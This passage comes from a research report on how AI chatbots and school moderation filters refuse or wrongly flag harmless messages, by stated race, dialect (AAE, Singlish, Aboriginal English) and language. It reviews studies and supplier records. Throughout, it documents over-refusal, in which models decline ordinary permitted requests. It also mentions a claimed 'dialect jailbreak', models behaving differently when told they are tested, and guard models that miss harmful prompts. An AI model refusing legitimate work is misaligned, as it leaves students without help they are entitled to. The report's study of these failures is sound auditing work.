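However, the white biography drew 16 points more refusals than plain Standard English with no biography. Adding a biography therefore had about twice the effect of changing "White" to "Black". The reason is unclear. Every biography also gave a job and asked for help, but asking for help is unlikely to be the cause by itself, since the AAE and Singlish instructions also did so and drew few refusals. A biography that mentioned the job but no race or nationality would have helped to separate these explanations.

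The ranking also depends on what counts as a refusal. Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were hard, and the white biography received the most of them. A researcher who counted only hard refusals would have concluded that Gemma almost never refused anyone and refused white users slightly more often than other users.

### Whether dialect lowers refusals

Haq and Saldías conclude that writing in a dialect reduces refusals to almost zero, an effect they call a "dialect jailbreak". They base this on the combined refusal rates for the three instructions without a biography (3.6%) and the three with one (22.8%). But one of the instructions without a biography was in Standard English, and refusals fell there too, from 20.7% with the white biography to 4.5% without it. Most of the apparent effect of dialect therefore comes from leaving out the biography.

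The fair comparison for the AAE prompts is with Standard English prompts that had no biography. Gemma refused 119 of the AAE prompts and 100 of the Standard English ones, a gap of 0.9 percentage points. The researchers estimated the gap at 0.6 points using a statistical model. If the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples, the data are consistent with a gap between about −0.4 and 2.1 points. They do not show that AAE lowers refusals, and they are consistent with a modest increase.

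Gemma's refusal rate was 3.7 points lower after the Singlish instruction than after the Standard English one, a gap far too large to be chance. The cause could be Singlish, or something else about the particular sentence that Haq and Saldías used.

Haq and Saldías wrote only one instruction for each dialect. The Singlish one uses the word "answer" where the Standard English one uses "response", which might be enough to change how Gemma handles an unfinished sentence. The AAE instruction includes the words "hit with a me a quick lil'", which look like a typing error. No native speakers wrote the instructions, though Haq and Saldías checked them against published descriptions of both dialects. Repeating one sentence 2,201 times gives a precise estimate for that sentence but little evidence about other sentences in the same dialect.

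About 98% of the refusals were soft, and in some the model simply asked the user for the full prompt. That is a reasonable reply to "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion", which stops mid-sentence. Haq and Saldías argue that the same unfinished sentences appeared in every version, so their vagueness cannot explain why the refusal rates differ.

This answer works well for the Black and white biographies, which were otherwise identical, but less well for dialect, where the whole instruction changed. The instruction affects whether Gemma treats the text as a sentence to complete or a message sent too early. It makes sense to count these replies because a student who has to repeat a request still loses time, but they are weak evidence that safety training makes Gemma respond differently to dialects.

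The counting method also limits how small a gap the study can detect. A program found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "please provide". Two reviewers checked 504 replies and found no wrongly counted refusals, but they found two or three refusals among the 336 replies the program had classified as answers. At that rate, the program would miss about 16 refusals for each instruction. The counts for AAE and Standard English differ by only 19 refusals, so the gap could change noticeably if the program missed more refusals in one variety than the other.

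Haq and Saldías also worry that a model that is less cautious with dialect might answer requests it ought to refuse. They used only harmless prompts, so their experiment could not test this. They never combined a biography with a dialect instruction, though a student who writes in AAE and whose stored profile lists them as Black would give the model both cues at once.

### Matched tweets in AAE and Standard English

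Using real posts avoids relying on one invented sentence. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 AAE tweets from the collection by Blodgett and colleagues and Standard English versions that paid workers wrote. In one pair, the tweet begins "He up stairs right now" and the Standard English version begins "He is upstairs right now".

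The experiment tested whether models apply stereotypes to AAE by asking three of them to score each tweet from 1 to 5 for 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness. Refusals were a side result. Llama-3.1-8B refused to score 42% of the AAE tweets and 39% of the Standard English ones. DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model almost never refused.

The three-point dialect gap is about as large as chance alone could produce with this many tweets, if each tweet is counted once and the two sets are treated as independent. Analyzing the split pairs, as was done for the filters, would test this more clearly. That analysis would also have to account for how the paid workers may have toned down some tweets when they rewrote them in Standard English.

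The task probably caused most of the refusals. Llama's refusals usually included an objection to profiling or judging individuals, which is sensible when the task is to score someone's tweet for laziness. When Kondapally and colleagues put both versions of a tweet in one prompt, the refusal rate fell to 11%. The rate was necessarily the same for both dialects, because each refusal covered both tweets.

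The team later trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This also reduced refusals, to 5.5% for AAE and 2.9% for Standard English. The gap shrank only slightly, from 3 points to 2.6, and the refusal rate for AAE was now almost twice the rate for Standard English. A supplier that reported only the fall in overall refusals would overlook the remaining disparity.

The closest school equivalent is feedback on writing. A student who pastes in a paragraph and asks how good it is wants the model to judge the text, not its author's intelligence. A model that failed to distinguish the two might refuse some of these requests, and the paragraph it had to judge would be in the student's own English.

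### How much depends on the task

Four of these studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so its results show how much refusal rates depend on the task. The first three rows of the table come from Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, the fourth from *Behavioral Coherence*, the fifth from Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, and the last two from Kondapally and colleagues.

| Task | Identity or dialect in the prompt | Share refused |
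|---|---|---|
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | Persona for the model | 0.04% |
| Rate how polite a text is | Persona for the model | 0.16% |
| Rate how offensive a text is | Persona for the model | 6.1% |
| Fill in a survey on abortion stigma | Persona for the model | 8–10% |
| Answer political survey questions | Biography of the user | 29.7% |
| Score a tweet for traits such as laziness | Tweet in Standard English | 39% |
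| Score a tweet for traits such as laziness | Tweet in AAE | 42% |

The studies counted refusals in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. But the same model refused almost nothing in the logic task and about two-fifths of the tweets, while switching from Standard English to AAE raised the refusal rate by three percentage points. To learn how often a model will refuse its students, a school needs to test it on schoolwork, because a rate from political surveys or personality ratings could be wrong by a factor of hundreds.

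There is fairly strong evidence that stated identity can change how often particular models refuse. Biographies roughly tripled Claude 3 Opus's refusal rate, and a single word changed Gemma's rate by several percentage points. However, the effect does not always disadvantage the same people, and some models hardly show it. Schools and suppliers therefore cannot predict it from identity alone, and changing models may remove or reverse it.

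There is much less evidence on dialect cues. The gap for AAE was 0.9 points in Gemma and 3 points in Llama-3.1-8B, and neither is clearly different from zero. Three other models almost never refused in either variety. These results make a very large gap for AAE unlikely in the models and tasks tested. They do not show that dialect generally protects users from refusals, because the evidence for that is limited to one Singlish sentence and one model. None of the dialect experiments included Aboriginal English, messages written by students, or a model released in 2026.

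A low refusal rate also does not guarantee that students get equally good answers, as Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found in *Lost in Translation* when they gave 34 open-weight models English prompts of varying fluency. Even a 0.9-point gap in refusal rates would matter if it held for schoolwork, because it would add nearly two refusals for every 200 harmless messages in AAE.

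## Refusals across languages and what they imply for multilingual learners

Multilingual learners can write to a chatbot in three ways. A Spanish speaker might ask about simultaneous equations entirely in Spanish ("¿Es la eliminación el método más fácil aquí?"), in a mix of Spanish and English ("Is eliminación the easiest method aquí?") or in learner's English ("Elimination is the method more easy here?"). Nearly all the research on refusals concerns messages written entirely in another language. These studies usually pair an English prompt with its translation.

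### Neutral prompts in English and Swahili

*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 4,900 pairs of English and Swahili prompts. Each prompt began a sentence about a social group, such as "A refugee tends to...", and the model had to finish it in a few words. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts (3.4%) and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

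Race and ethnicity accounted for 104 of the 169 refusals. In addition to prompts about a "Black person", GPT-5.2 refused 11.8% of those about an "Asian person" and 8.9% of those about a "Jewish person". The researchers count all of these as false refusals because the prompts were neutral. That is debatable, since a sentence about what an ethnic group "tends to" do invites a stereotype and declining to finish it can be sensible, although it is odd for a model to decline only in English.

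The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 reacts to particular English words more than to their meaning, because developers do most of their safety training and testing in English. They could not inspect GPT-5.2, so they looked inside Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open-weight model. At each stage of processing, they checked which words the model was closest to producing. When the input was in Swahili, even the best position reached by the English name of the group averaged worse than 40,000th out of about 150,000 candidates. This fits the explanation, but the check used only 27 prompt pairs and a far smaller model.

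Two weaknesses make the zero refusal rate for Swahili less certain. The Swahili prompts came from Google Translate, and native speakers found repeated errors in them, including wrong names for some groups, which might not trigger refusals that the right names would. The paper also explains how another model judged stereotypes and tone, but not how the researchers identified refusals. If they searched for English phrases such as "I can't", they would have missed any refusals written in Swahili.

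OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless prompts that seem toxic, came with a refusal detector that worked only in English. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) had to add French and German word lists, drawn from replies that models had written in those languages.

An older OpenAI model showed the opposite pattern on medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), GPT-4o refused none of the questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These figures include only hard refusals that gave no useful information. A Swahili-speaking student might therefore be refused more or less often than an English-speaking classmate, depending on the model and the subject. With current models, the difference on factual questions may be close to zero.

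### Harmless and harmful prompts in five Indian languages

Over-refusal in a home language was more consistent in a test of Indian languages. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave the same 200 harmless prompts in English and five Indian languages to four open-weight models, including Sarvam-M, which is adapted for Indian languages. They mainly tested whether models behave differently when told that they are being tested. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused in the condition closest to ordinary use, in which the prompt began with "You are a helpful AI assistant" in the language of the question.

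| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.5 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Sarvam-M | 1.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Every model refused more often in every Indian language than in English. The average refusal rate was 6.9% in the Indian languages and 1.6% in English. At those rates, a student who sent 200 harmless messages would get about 14 refusals in an Indian language, compared with three in English. Some of the individual differences are too small to mean much. Gemma, for instance, refused five times in Hindi and twice in English. But it refused 29 times in Kannada, which is far too many to be chance.

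Some of these replies were not refusals in the usual sense. The team had a language model label the replies and told it to count any reply without substantive help as a refusal, so a confused answer could qualify. Native speakers reviewed 320 labels in each Indian language. They agreed with at least 92% of the labels in four languages but only 79% in Telugu, where every disputed label was a "refusal" that the reviewer considered an answer. The Telugu refusal rates are therefore probably too high. Machine translation of the harmless prompts may also have raised the rates in all five languages, because asking for clarification is a reasonable response to a garbled question but could be labeled a refusal.

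For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had native speakers, rather than machines, translate their prompts into 12 South Asian languages. The prompts included 125 harmless ones. They tested ten models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that some refused harmless prompts too often in languages with little training text, so bad translation is unlikely to be the whole explanation for such refusals.

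Garg and colleagues also gave the models 199 harmful prompts. Developers intend models to refuse these, so a high refusal rate is not over-refusal. Gemma-3-27B refused 93.0% of the prompts in Kannada and 71.9% in English, while Qwen3-32B refused 63.8% in Kannada and 80.9% in English.

Together with the table, these figures suggest that the two models have different problems in Kannada. Gemma was more cautious overall, refusing more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. Qwen3-32B was worse at telling them apart, since it refused 17 percentage points fewer of the harmful prompts and 5 points more of the harmless ones. Kannada-speaking students would therefore have more harmless questions refused by Qwen3-32B. Someone who had tested only harmful prompts would have concluded that the model was more permissive in Kannada, and might have expected fewer such refusals.

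Many multilingual safety tests use only harmful prompts. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), for example, uses 100 of them in English and Somali, so it can show whether a model's protections weaken in Somali but not whether the model refuses ordinary questions from Somali-speaking students.

One possible reason protections weaken is that a model can detect harm without acting on it. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), researchers could use models' internal activity to separate harmful from harmless prompts even in languages with little training text where the models often failed to refuse harmful ones. This does not explain why the models also refused an average of 9.8% of the harmless prompts in those languages.

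### Guard models in ten African languages

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested moderation filters called guard models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. None of these is among the eight languages Microsoft used to train and test its own filters.

A language model wrote two safe and two unsafe English prompts for each local scenario. One scenario concerned fake charities for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A safe prompt was a question about how to register a charity there legally, and an unsafe one was a request for a fraudulent email in the name of the UN refugee agency. A filter based only on topic will misclassify one of them. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, which native speakers reviewed and corrected.

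In the African languages, Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while the other guard models, including PolyGuard, DynaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma, tended to flag harmless ones. A school that used Llama Guard might therefore block few harmless questions in Hausa but overlook threats, while one that used ShieldGemma might overlook fewer threats but block more harmless questions.

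Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 score of 53.1% or less, averaged over the safe and unsafe prompts. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, since about half of the prompts were safe. When Azime and colleagues asked commercial general-purpose models to classify the same prompts, those models wrongly flagged far fewer safe prompts and missed far fewer unsafe ones.

A capable model can still treat languages unequally. The team also tried using commercial models to grade other models' replies. With Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, grading failed or was blocked for 12 of 350 safe prompts in English (3.4%) and 40 of 370 in African languages (10.8%). GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded all 823 safe prompts in both. The researchers stopped the Claude test early to save money, so its English and African-language prompts may not match exactly. It is also unclear whether Claude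 itself or a filter around it caused the failures.

When models failed to help with an unsafe prompt in an African language, it was often because the reply was incoherent, incomplete or in the wrong language. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance". They rated the language quality of Llama 3.1 8B's replies at 8.4 out of 100 in the African languages and 74.1 in English. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a much stronger model, the scores were 86.2 and 99.0. Poor replies would also leave students' harmless questions unanswered, and a study that defines refusal as broadly as Garg and colleagues do would count some of these replies as refusals.

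### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Two larger benchmarks test over-refusal in many languages, using prompts deliberately written to be close to what a model should refuse. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) produced 8,400 such prompts in seven languages for *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*. A typical one is a request for a picture that pokes fun at a politician "while respecting their rights". LLaMA2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, refused 61% of the English prompts, 16% of the Japanese, 8% of the French, 6% of the Chinese and 1% of the Italian.

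Pan and colleagues suggest that models are more cautious in languages where they have had less safety training. That might explain why LLaMA2-7B refused more in Japanese than in Italian, but it cannot explain why English, which usually gets the most safety training, had by far the highest rate. The prompts were written separately in each language, so the English ones may have looked more dangerous. The gap between languages was much smaller in a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which refused 9% of the English prompts and 5% to 7% of the French, Italian and Japanese ones.

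To make the prompts more comparable, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, took harmful English requests, removed the words that made them harmful, translated what was left and filled the gaps with harmless words. Across 60 languages, Qwen3.5-27B refused an average of 3.5% of the resulting prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8%. With a second set of source requests and 44 languages, the averages were 17.0% and 45.1%. A supplier's choice of model could therefore matter more to multilingual learners than the language they write in.

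These rates are too high to apply to homework because the prompts were designed to resemble harmful requests. Some of the prompts may also deserve a refusal. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers agreed that a prompt was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked.

### Messages that mix languages

Many bilingual students switch languages within a sentence, but tests of how often models refuse harmless messages of this kind are hard to find. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) covers 16 mixtures of English and another language, but it tests comprehension rather than refusals. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compared answers in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. Three models gave false answers about as often in Hinglish as in Hindi, and far more often in both than in English.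 Refusals might follow the same pattern, but the study did not measure them.

Translation tests cannot show how often a model refuses messages that mix two languages, because that rate need not lie between the rates for each language alone. For example, GPT-5.2 refused some prompts about a "Black person" in English but none in Swahili. It might also refuse a Swahili sentence containing the English phrase if the phrase is the trigger, but it might not if the language of the whole sentence matters more. The experiment had no mixed prompts, so its results are compatible with both explanations.

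Mixing languages can also create an ambiguity that neither language has alone. Suppose a German-speaking student types "I don't get die second equation", using the German word for "the". A filter that uses a word list might mistake "die" for the English verb. Comparing English prompts with German ones would miss this problem, because the fully English sentence does not contain "die" and a filter set up for German would presumably allow it in a German sentence.

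Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used each language's own script, but students with an English keyboard often type Hindi or Tamil in Latin letters. A model that handles Hindi well in its usual script may do worse with these improvised spellings.

### Learner's English

Direct tests of refusals are equally scarce for learners' English. The nearest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who used random typing errors as a control for dialect and found that they hardly changed the false positive rate of OpenAI's filter. But unlike random typing errors, learners' errors often carry over grammar and vocabulary from their first language, and some produce a real English word with an unfortunate meaning.

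The Spanish verb "molestar" means "to bother", so a Spanish speaker might politely ask in English, "Can I molest you with a question about fractions?" A filter for sexual content could easily flag this question. It would be much less likely to flag the correct Spanish or English version, so a translation test that compares only those two could miss the problem.

Experiments that state the user's identity also do not test how a model handles a learner's writing. In the one by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the exam questions that followed the biographies were in fluent English, so a moderation filter that checked only the student's question would have no learner's errors to detect.

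Soft refusals are especially hard to count among multilingual learners. If a student asks "Elimination is the method more easy here?" and the chatbot replies "Could you rephrase that?", it may have failed to parse the question, or it may be avoiding one that a teacher would understand immediately. Paired prompts would help here too, and researchers could take the errors from the corrected learner essays that developers of grammar checkers already use.

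## What records from chatbots in schools show

The tests described so far mostly used text that researchers wrote, translated or collected from social media. School chatbots receive students' real questions, and their suppliers can count every message the filters stop, but few publish these counts. No public audit appears to report how often a chatbot used in schools blocks or refuses students by dialect. There appears to be none for Aboriginal English, although three Australian states now run their own chatbots. Public records show how often some filters flag students overall and, in a few cases, how many of the flags were wrong.

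### A maths tutor on WhatsApp

The most detailed record comes from Rori, a maths tutor that students reach through WhatsApp, a messaging app. *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (Levonian and Henkel, 2024) describes its safeguards and first results, and *Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning* (Levonian, Henkel and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account. Both papers cover one short conversation that new users have before they practise maths. In it, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 encourages students to believe that ability grows with practice and asks which maths topic they find difficult.

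Rori first checks each message against a list of unambiguous curse words. The team included the list because teachers and parents find it easier to understand than a statistical model. OpenAI's moderation model then scores the message in 11 categories. GPT-3.5's replies go through the same filter.

To set the filter's cut-offs, 17 educators and system designers sent the chatbot disruptive, abusive or graphic messages. Across 57 conversations, they identified 39 messages that the filter should have flagged. These gave the team examples of what to catch, but to check for wrong flags, the team would also need many harmless messages in the students' own English.

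For most categories of flagged message, the chatbot discards the message and asks the student to continue with a more appropriate one, but doesn't say which word caused the problem. If a message is flagged for self-harm, threats or sexual content involving minors, the chatbot ends the conversation, tells the student that a real person needs to look at the message, and emails the team.

In December 2023, 109 students in six classrooms tried the conversation, and the filter flagged nothing. The student message with the highest score, 0.045, was a typo. The team then offered the conversation to people using Rori outside school. Between February 13 and May 1, 2024, 8,168 students sent 54,384 messages, and the filter flagged at most 43 of them, fewer than 8 in 10,000.

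The flags occurred in 27 conversations, and the researchers judged that every flagged message deserved some correction. The filter assigned the wrong severity to one message, classifying violent language as a sign of self-harm. This ended the conversation when a request to rephrase would have been enough.

By this count, the filter had no false positives. If the messages are independent, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 18,000. At that highest rate, a student who sends 200 messages a year would be wrongly flagged about once every 90 years.

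Ordinary homework questions would probably produce more wrong flags, because Rori's students had little room to write anything that could be wrongly flagged. The chatbot asked the questions and stopped after about ten turns. In the classroom trial, about two-thirds of student messages were single words, even in the conversations that students rated most highly. The low rate of wrong flags also depends on the cut-off scores. Another 48 conversations contained a message that scored at least 0.1 without being flagged, and in eight of these the researchers found nothing to correct. Setting every cut-off at 0.1 would have wrongly flagged at least one message in each of those eight.

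Rori works in English, and its main users are low-income middle-school students in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda. The people who used it outside school may have been a different group. *Detecting Student Intent for Chat-Based Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2025) describes a sample of new users from July and August 2024. Of the 157 who gave a country, 82% said Nigeria or Ghana. Of the 141 who gave an age, 30% were under 18, and the median age was 19.

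Many people in West Africa speak an English-based pidgin or creole, such as Krio in Sierra Leone, so the messages probably included some nonstandard English. But the researchers did not sort the messages by variety, and an answer like "yes" is written the same way in all of these varieties. The results are reassuring about this filter in a tightly structured conversation, but they do not measure a difference between dialects.

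### When a second filter stands in front of the model

OpenAI's moderation can cause more trouble when students write freely. In Skill Struck's chat, for example, it stops monster stories that Claude accepts. Skill Struck's *Why are my student's chats getting flagged?*, updated in January 2026, explains that the filter tries to predict whether a message could lead to violent or graphic content.

A student's message has to get past OpenAI's filter and then Anthropic's own safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's filter wrongly stops a share *a* of harmless messages, Claude and its safeguards would wrongly stop a share *b*, and *o* is the share that both would stop. The share of harmless messages that get no answer is:

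*a* + *b* − *o*

This can never be lower than the larger of *a* and *b*. Claude might recognize that the monsters are fictional, but it never receives the message. For the same reason, switching to a language model with no dialect gap could leave a supplier's students almost as badly off if the gap came from the filter in front of the model.

Skill Struck's advice to reword the message or add its educational context leaves the student to work around the filter's mistake. A fluent writer can easily add "This is for a short story in English class", but a student who has used "deadly" as praise must guess which word caused the block and then think of a Standard English replacement.

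Having to reword wrongly flagged messages can widen the gap between students. In a hypothetical case, one student has one message wrongly flagged and each attempt at rewording succeeds 80% of the time, so the student needs 1.25 attempts on average. A classmate who has two messages wrongly flagged and succeeds only half the time needs four. The classmate gets twice as many wrong flags but has more than three times as much extra work. The gap in extra work exceeds the gap in wrong flags whenever the students who get more flags also find rewording harder.

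Failed attempts may also make the student look worse to staff. According to Skill Struck's *Why aren't students being locked out of the chat*, from December 2024, the chatbot does not answer a flagged message, the teacher and administrators get an alert, and the student must refresh the page to continue. Skill Struck's *What Happens When a Student Is Flagged for Self-Harm or Violent Language*, from January 2026, says email alerts depend on the school's settings. If every failed attempt produces an alert, staff would receive an average of four alerts about the second student and 1.25 about the first, though neither wrote anything harmful.

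### EdChat and Corella

South Australia's education department began testing its chatbot, EdChat, in 2023. Microsoft's *Learning in the AI era* describes an eight-week first trial with more than 1,500 students at eight schools. EdChat used Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft filter whose list of eight training languages does not mention varieties of English. The department also logged every interaction. Its chief information officer, Daniel Hughes, concluded that EdChat was safe for schools, though a safe filter can still block many harmless questions. He also concluded that the department could now adjust the controls for different groups of students.

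South Australia's Department for Education sends EdChat's notifications through the system that schools already use for internet filtering, and principals can delegate them to someone else, such as a wellbeing leader. The department does not monitor EdChat in real time, and if a student triggers the filter outside school hours, the notification may not arrive until the next school day. A principal who knows the community might recognise at once that "My cousin killed me with a ruler" means the cousin hit the student, if the notification includes the student's words.

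Two outside firms reviewed EdChat for South Australia's Department for Education in 2024. More than 10,000 students took part in the trial phases, and the main analysis covered 9,766 of them at 16 schools from July 2023 to June 2024. About 94% of student interactions concerned school subjects, led by English (23%) and science (20%). The review also compared students' use by gender and by how remote their school was, and rated the depth of their questions. The published appendices list every chart in the review, and none shows blocked prompts, notifications, language background or Aboriginal status.

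A language model sorted the review's interactions by subject, and any it could not place counted as unrelated to the curriculum. The reviewers accepted lower accuracy for this step and called the subject figures indicative only. If the model misinterpreted a student's dialect, it might have counted a science question as off-topic. This error would not have affected the student, but a school chatbot with topic restrictions could make the same mistake and refuse to answer.

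EdChat has enough records to reveal a fairly small dialect gap. The subject counts imply about 90,500 student interactions, each a series of messages sent less than an hour apart. Suppose 5% of these, or about 4,500, came from speakers of Aboriginal English. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of their interactions and 0.5% of other students', the log would contain about 45 wrongly flagged interactions from Aboriginal English speakers, rather than the 23 expected at the lower rate. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, unless a few students accounted for most of the flags. To do this analysis, the department would need to know which students spoke Aboriginal English and which flags were wrong.

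Queensland's education department has built a chatbot called Corella. Nundah News' *Banyo Researcher Sounds Warning as AI Chatbots Land* reported in May 2026 that every state school would have access by the start of June. Students in Years 9 and 10 could already use it, with a parent's consent, to draft and revise their own writing, and Years 7 and 8 were to follow. Corella's users will include teenagers from Far North Queensland, where some schools have many speakers of contact languages. The article does not discuss filters or flags. NSWEduChat, EdChat and Corella together could provide the first large body of evidence on Aboriginal English in real use.

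### Figures from American suppliers

Securly sells filtering and monitoring software to American schools. Its *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) covers 1,196,304 conversations in 1,312 school districts between December 2025 and February 2026. In 20% of the conversations, the software blocked or redirected at least one prompt for breaking the district's rules.

In 94.6% of these conversations, the student asked the chatbot to complete an assignment. Sexual content and hate together accounted for only 1.3%, or about 0.3% of all conversations. Dialect words that look obscene or hateful therefore cannot explain much of the 20%.

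The rule about assignments could still affect multilingual learners more than others. Securly's example of a prompt that broke the rule is a multiple-choice question about Puritanism, apparently copied from a worksheet. A fluent student can easily rephrase it as "Can you explain what the Puritans believed?", but a student still learning English may paste the question because they do not understand it. Securly has not published figures that would show whether this happens.

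Securly also counted prompts that its monitoring software flagged for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. The last column below shows the number of flags divided by the number of conversations.

| Chatbot | Conversations | Safety flags | Flags per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 508,218 | 19,580 | 3.9 |
| Gemini | 250,645 | 4,093 | 1.6 |
| Securly AI Chat | 334,244 | 438 | 0.13 |

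The true rates are probably higher, because only some of the districts used the software that produced the flags. ChatGPT's rate was about 30 times that of Securly's own chatbot, perhaps because students discuss personal matters more often with ChatGPT. If multilingual learners used ChatGPT more than their classmates did, a filter would flag them more often even if it treated every kind of English alike, so an audit has to compare students who use the same tool.

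MagicSchool, another supplier, moderates 8 to 10 million student messages a month. Its staff say in Anthropic's *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations* that general-purpose filters handled the language of self-harm and distress poorly. They added Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to judge these messages, and cut the false positive rate for self-harm and distress to about a third.

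The interview gives neither the old rate nor the new one. Eight million harmless messages a month would produce 80,000 wrong flags if the new rate were 1%, but only 800 if it were 0.01%. The improvement could also be smaller for some students than for others, since an overall rate mostly reflects the majority. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the model.

MagicSchool's *Student Moderations* explains that the system takes the assignment and the earlier conversation into account, and should ignore exaggerations such as "this homework is killing me". Such context might also help the system interpret "deadly". The "spam or nonsense" category is meant for gibberish and repeated characters, but a filter might mistake a sentence in Kriol or an improvised spelling for gibberish. Districts choose whether a category only flags a message or also blocks it, in which case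 the student sees a message written by the district.

Khan Academy's *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?* attributes some wrong flags to the company's emphasis on safety and says that staff regularly review flagged cases. Its *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?* says that a flag also sends an email to the parent or teacher responsible for the account. Neither page gives a rate.

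SchoolAI designed its screening to flag too much rather than too little. *Understanding District-Wide Alert Reports* describes a tool that shows administrators the share of messages with an alert for each school, teacher and student, using data from July 2026 onwards. The tool doesn't break down alerts by language or dialect, but a district could download them and combine them with its own records of students' languages. Alerts that staff dismiss could provide a rough count of wrong flags.

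### False alarms in school monitoring

Some schools use software that monitors everything students write on school accounts, not just messages to chatbots. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reported an Associated Press analysis of alerts from one such product, Gaggle, in Lawrence, Kansas. The district received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Over 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

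The two-thirds figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, which is different from the false positive rate. If Lawrence's students wrote a million harmless messages and documents in those ten months, about 800 false alarms would be a false positive rate of 0.08%. Real dangers are rare, so even a filter that is right about nearly every harmless message can produce mostly false alarms.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 cases in which the authorities hospitalised a student without consent under a state mental health law. Lurye does not report how many of these were mistakes. Lawrence officials credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

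The Lawrence figures became public only because journalists requested the records. Companies rarely disclose their false alarm rates. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Ten said they used AI to flag students' activity, and six said they had staff who reviewed the flags. O'Daffer and Bloss warn that biased algorithms may flag marginalised students more often, but a review of company websites cannot test this.

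### What a log would need to record

A supplier would need more than a list of alerts to measure a dialect gap from real use. The table shows the main fields, with invented entries for one message.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Message, whether or not the system flagged it | "That volcano video was deadly" | Gives the total needed for a rate |
| Tool and task | Science chatbot, open question | Allows fair comparisons |
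| Layer, version and cut-off | Moderation classifier, version 3, 0.5 | Separates filter blocks from model refusals |
| Category and score | Violence, 0.56 | Shows how close the decision was |
| What the student received | Block, no reason given | Identifies silent and soft refusals |
| Next attempt | Reworded once, then answered | Measures the extra work |
| Reviewer's verdict | Harmless | Identifies wrong flags |
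| Variety of English in the message | Aboriginal English | Allows comparison by dialect |
| Student's language background | Aboriginal English at home, Standard English at school | Allows comparison by student |

Records need a separate entry for refusals because tools that look for biased content usually miss them. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) tested several such tools on models' replies. The toxicity classifier toxic-bert flagged none of the refusals, since a polite refusal contains nothing toxic. A list of hurtful words flagged all of them, but only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was on the list. A Llama model acting as a judge identified the refusal as the harm in only about one case in fifteen. Frequent refusals could therefore make a chatbot appear to treat a group well if its supplier relied on toxic-bert or the Llama judge.

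Records need to show the variety of English used in each message, because students change how they write. *When Scaffolding Breaks* (2025) classified 14,736 queries from Korean students using a chatbot in English classes. About 42% were in English, 26% in Korean and 32% in a mixture of the two. Most of the mixed queries switched language within a sentence, for example to ask for the English equivalent of a Korean word. A single label for each student would have hidden this switching. Dialects are harder to label than Korean and English, so the supplier would need people who know the dialect to label at least a sample of messages. The same people should help decide which messages were wrongly flagged, because a reviewer who knows only Standard English may repeat the filter's mistake.

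Schools already hold some information about students' English. South Australia Department for Education's *AI tool saves teachers thousands of hours* (2025) describes an EdChat app that helps teachers assess a student's English on a scale called Learning English: Achievement and Proficiency. The department could compare wrong flags across its levels, but it would have to attach the level to each message before removing students' names. Securly, for example, works with data that no longer identifies anyone, so it could not add such a label later.

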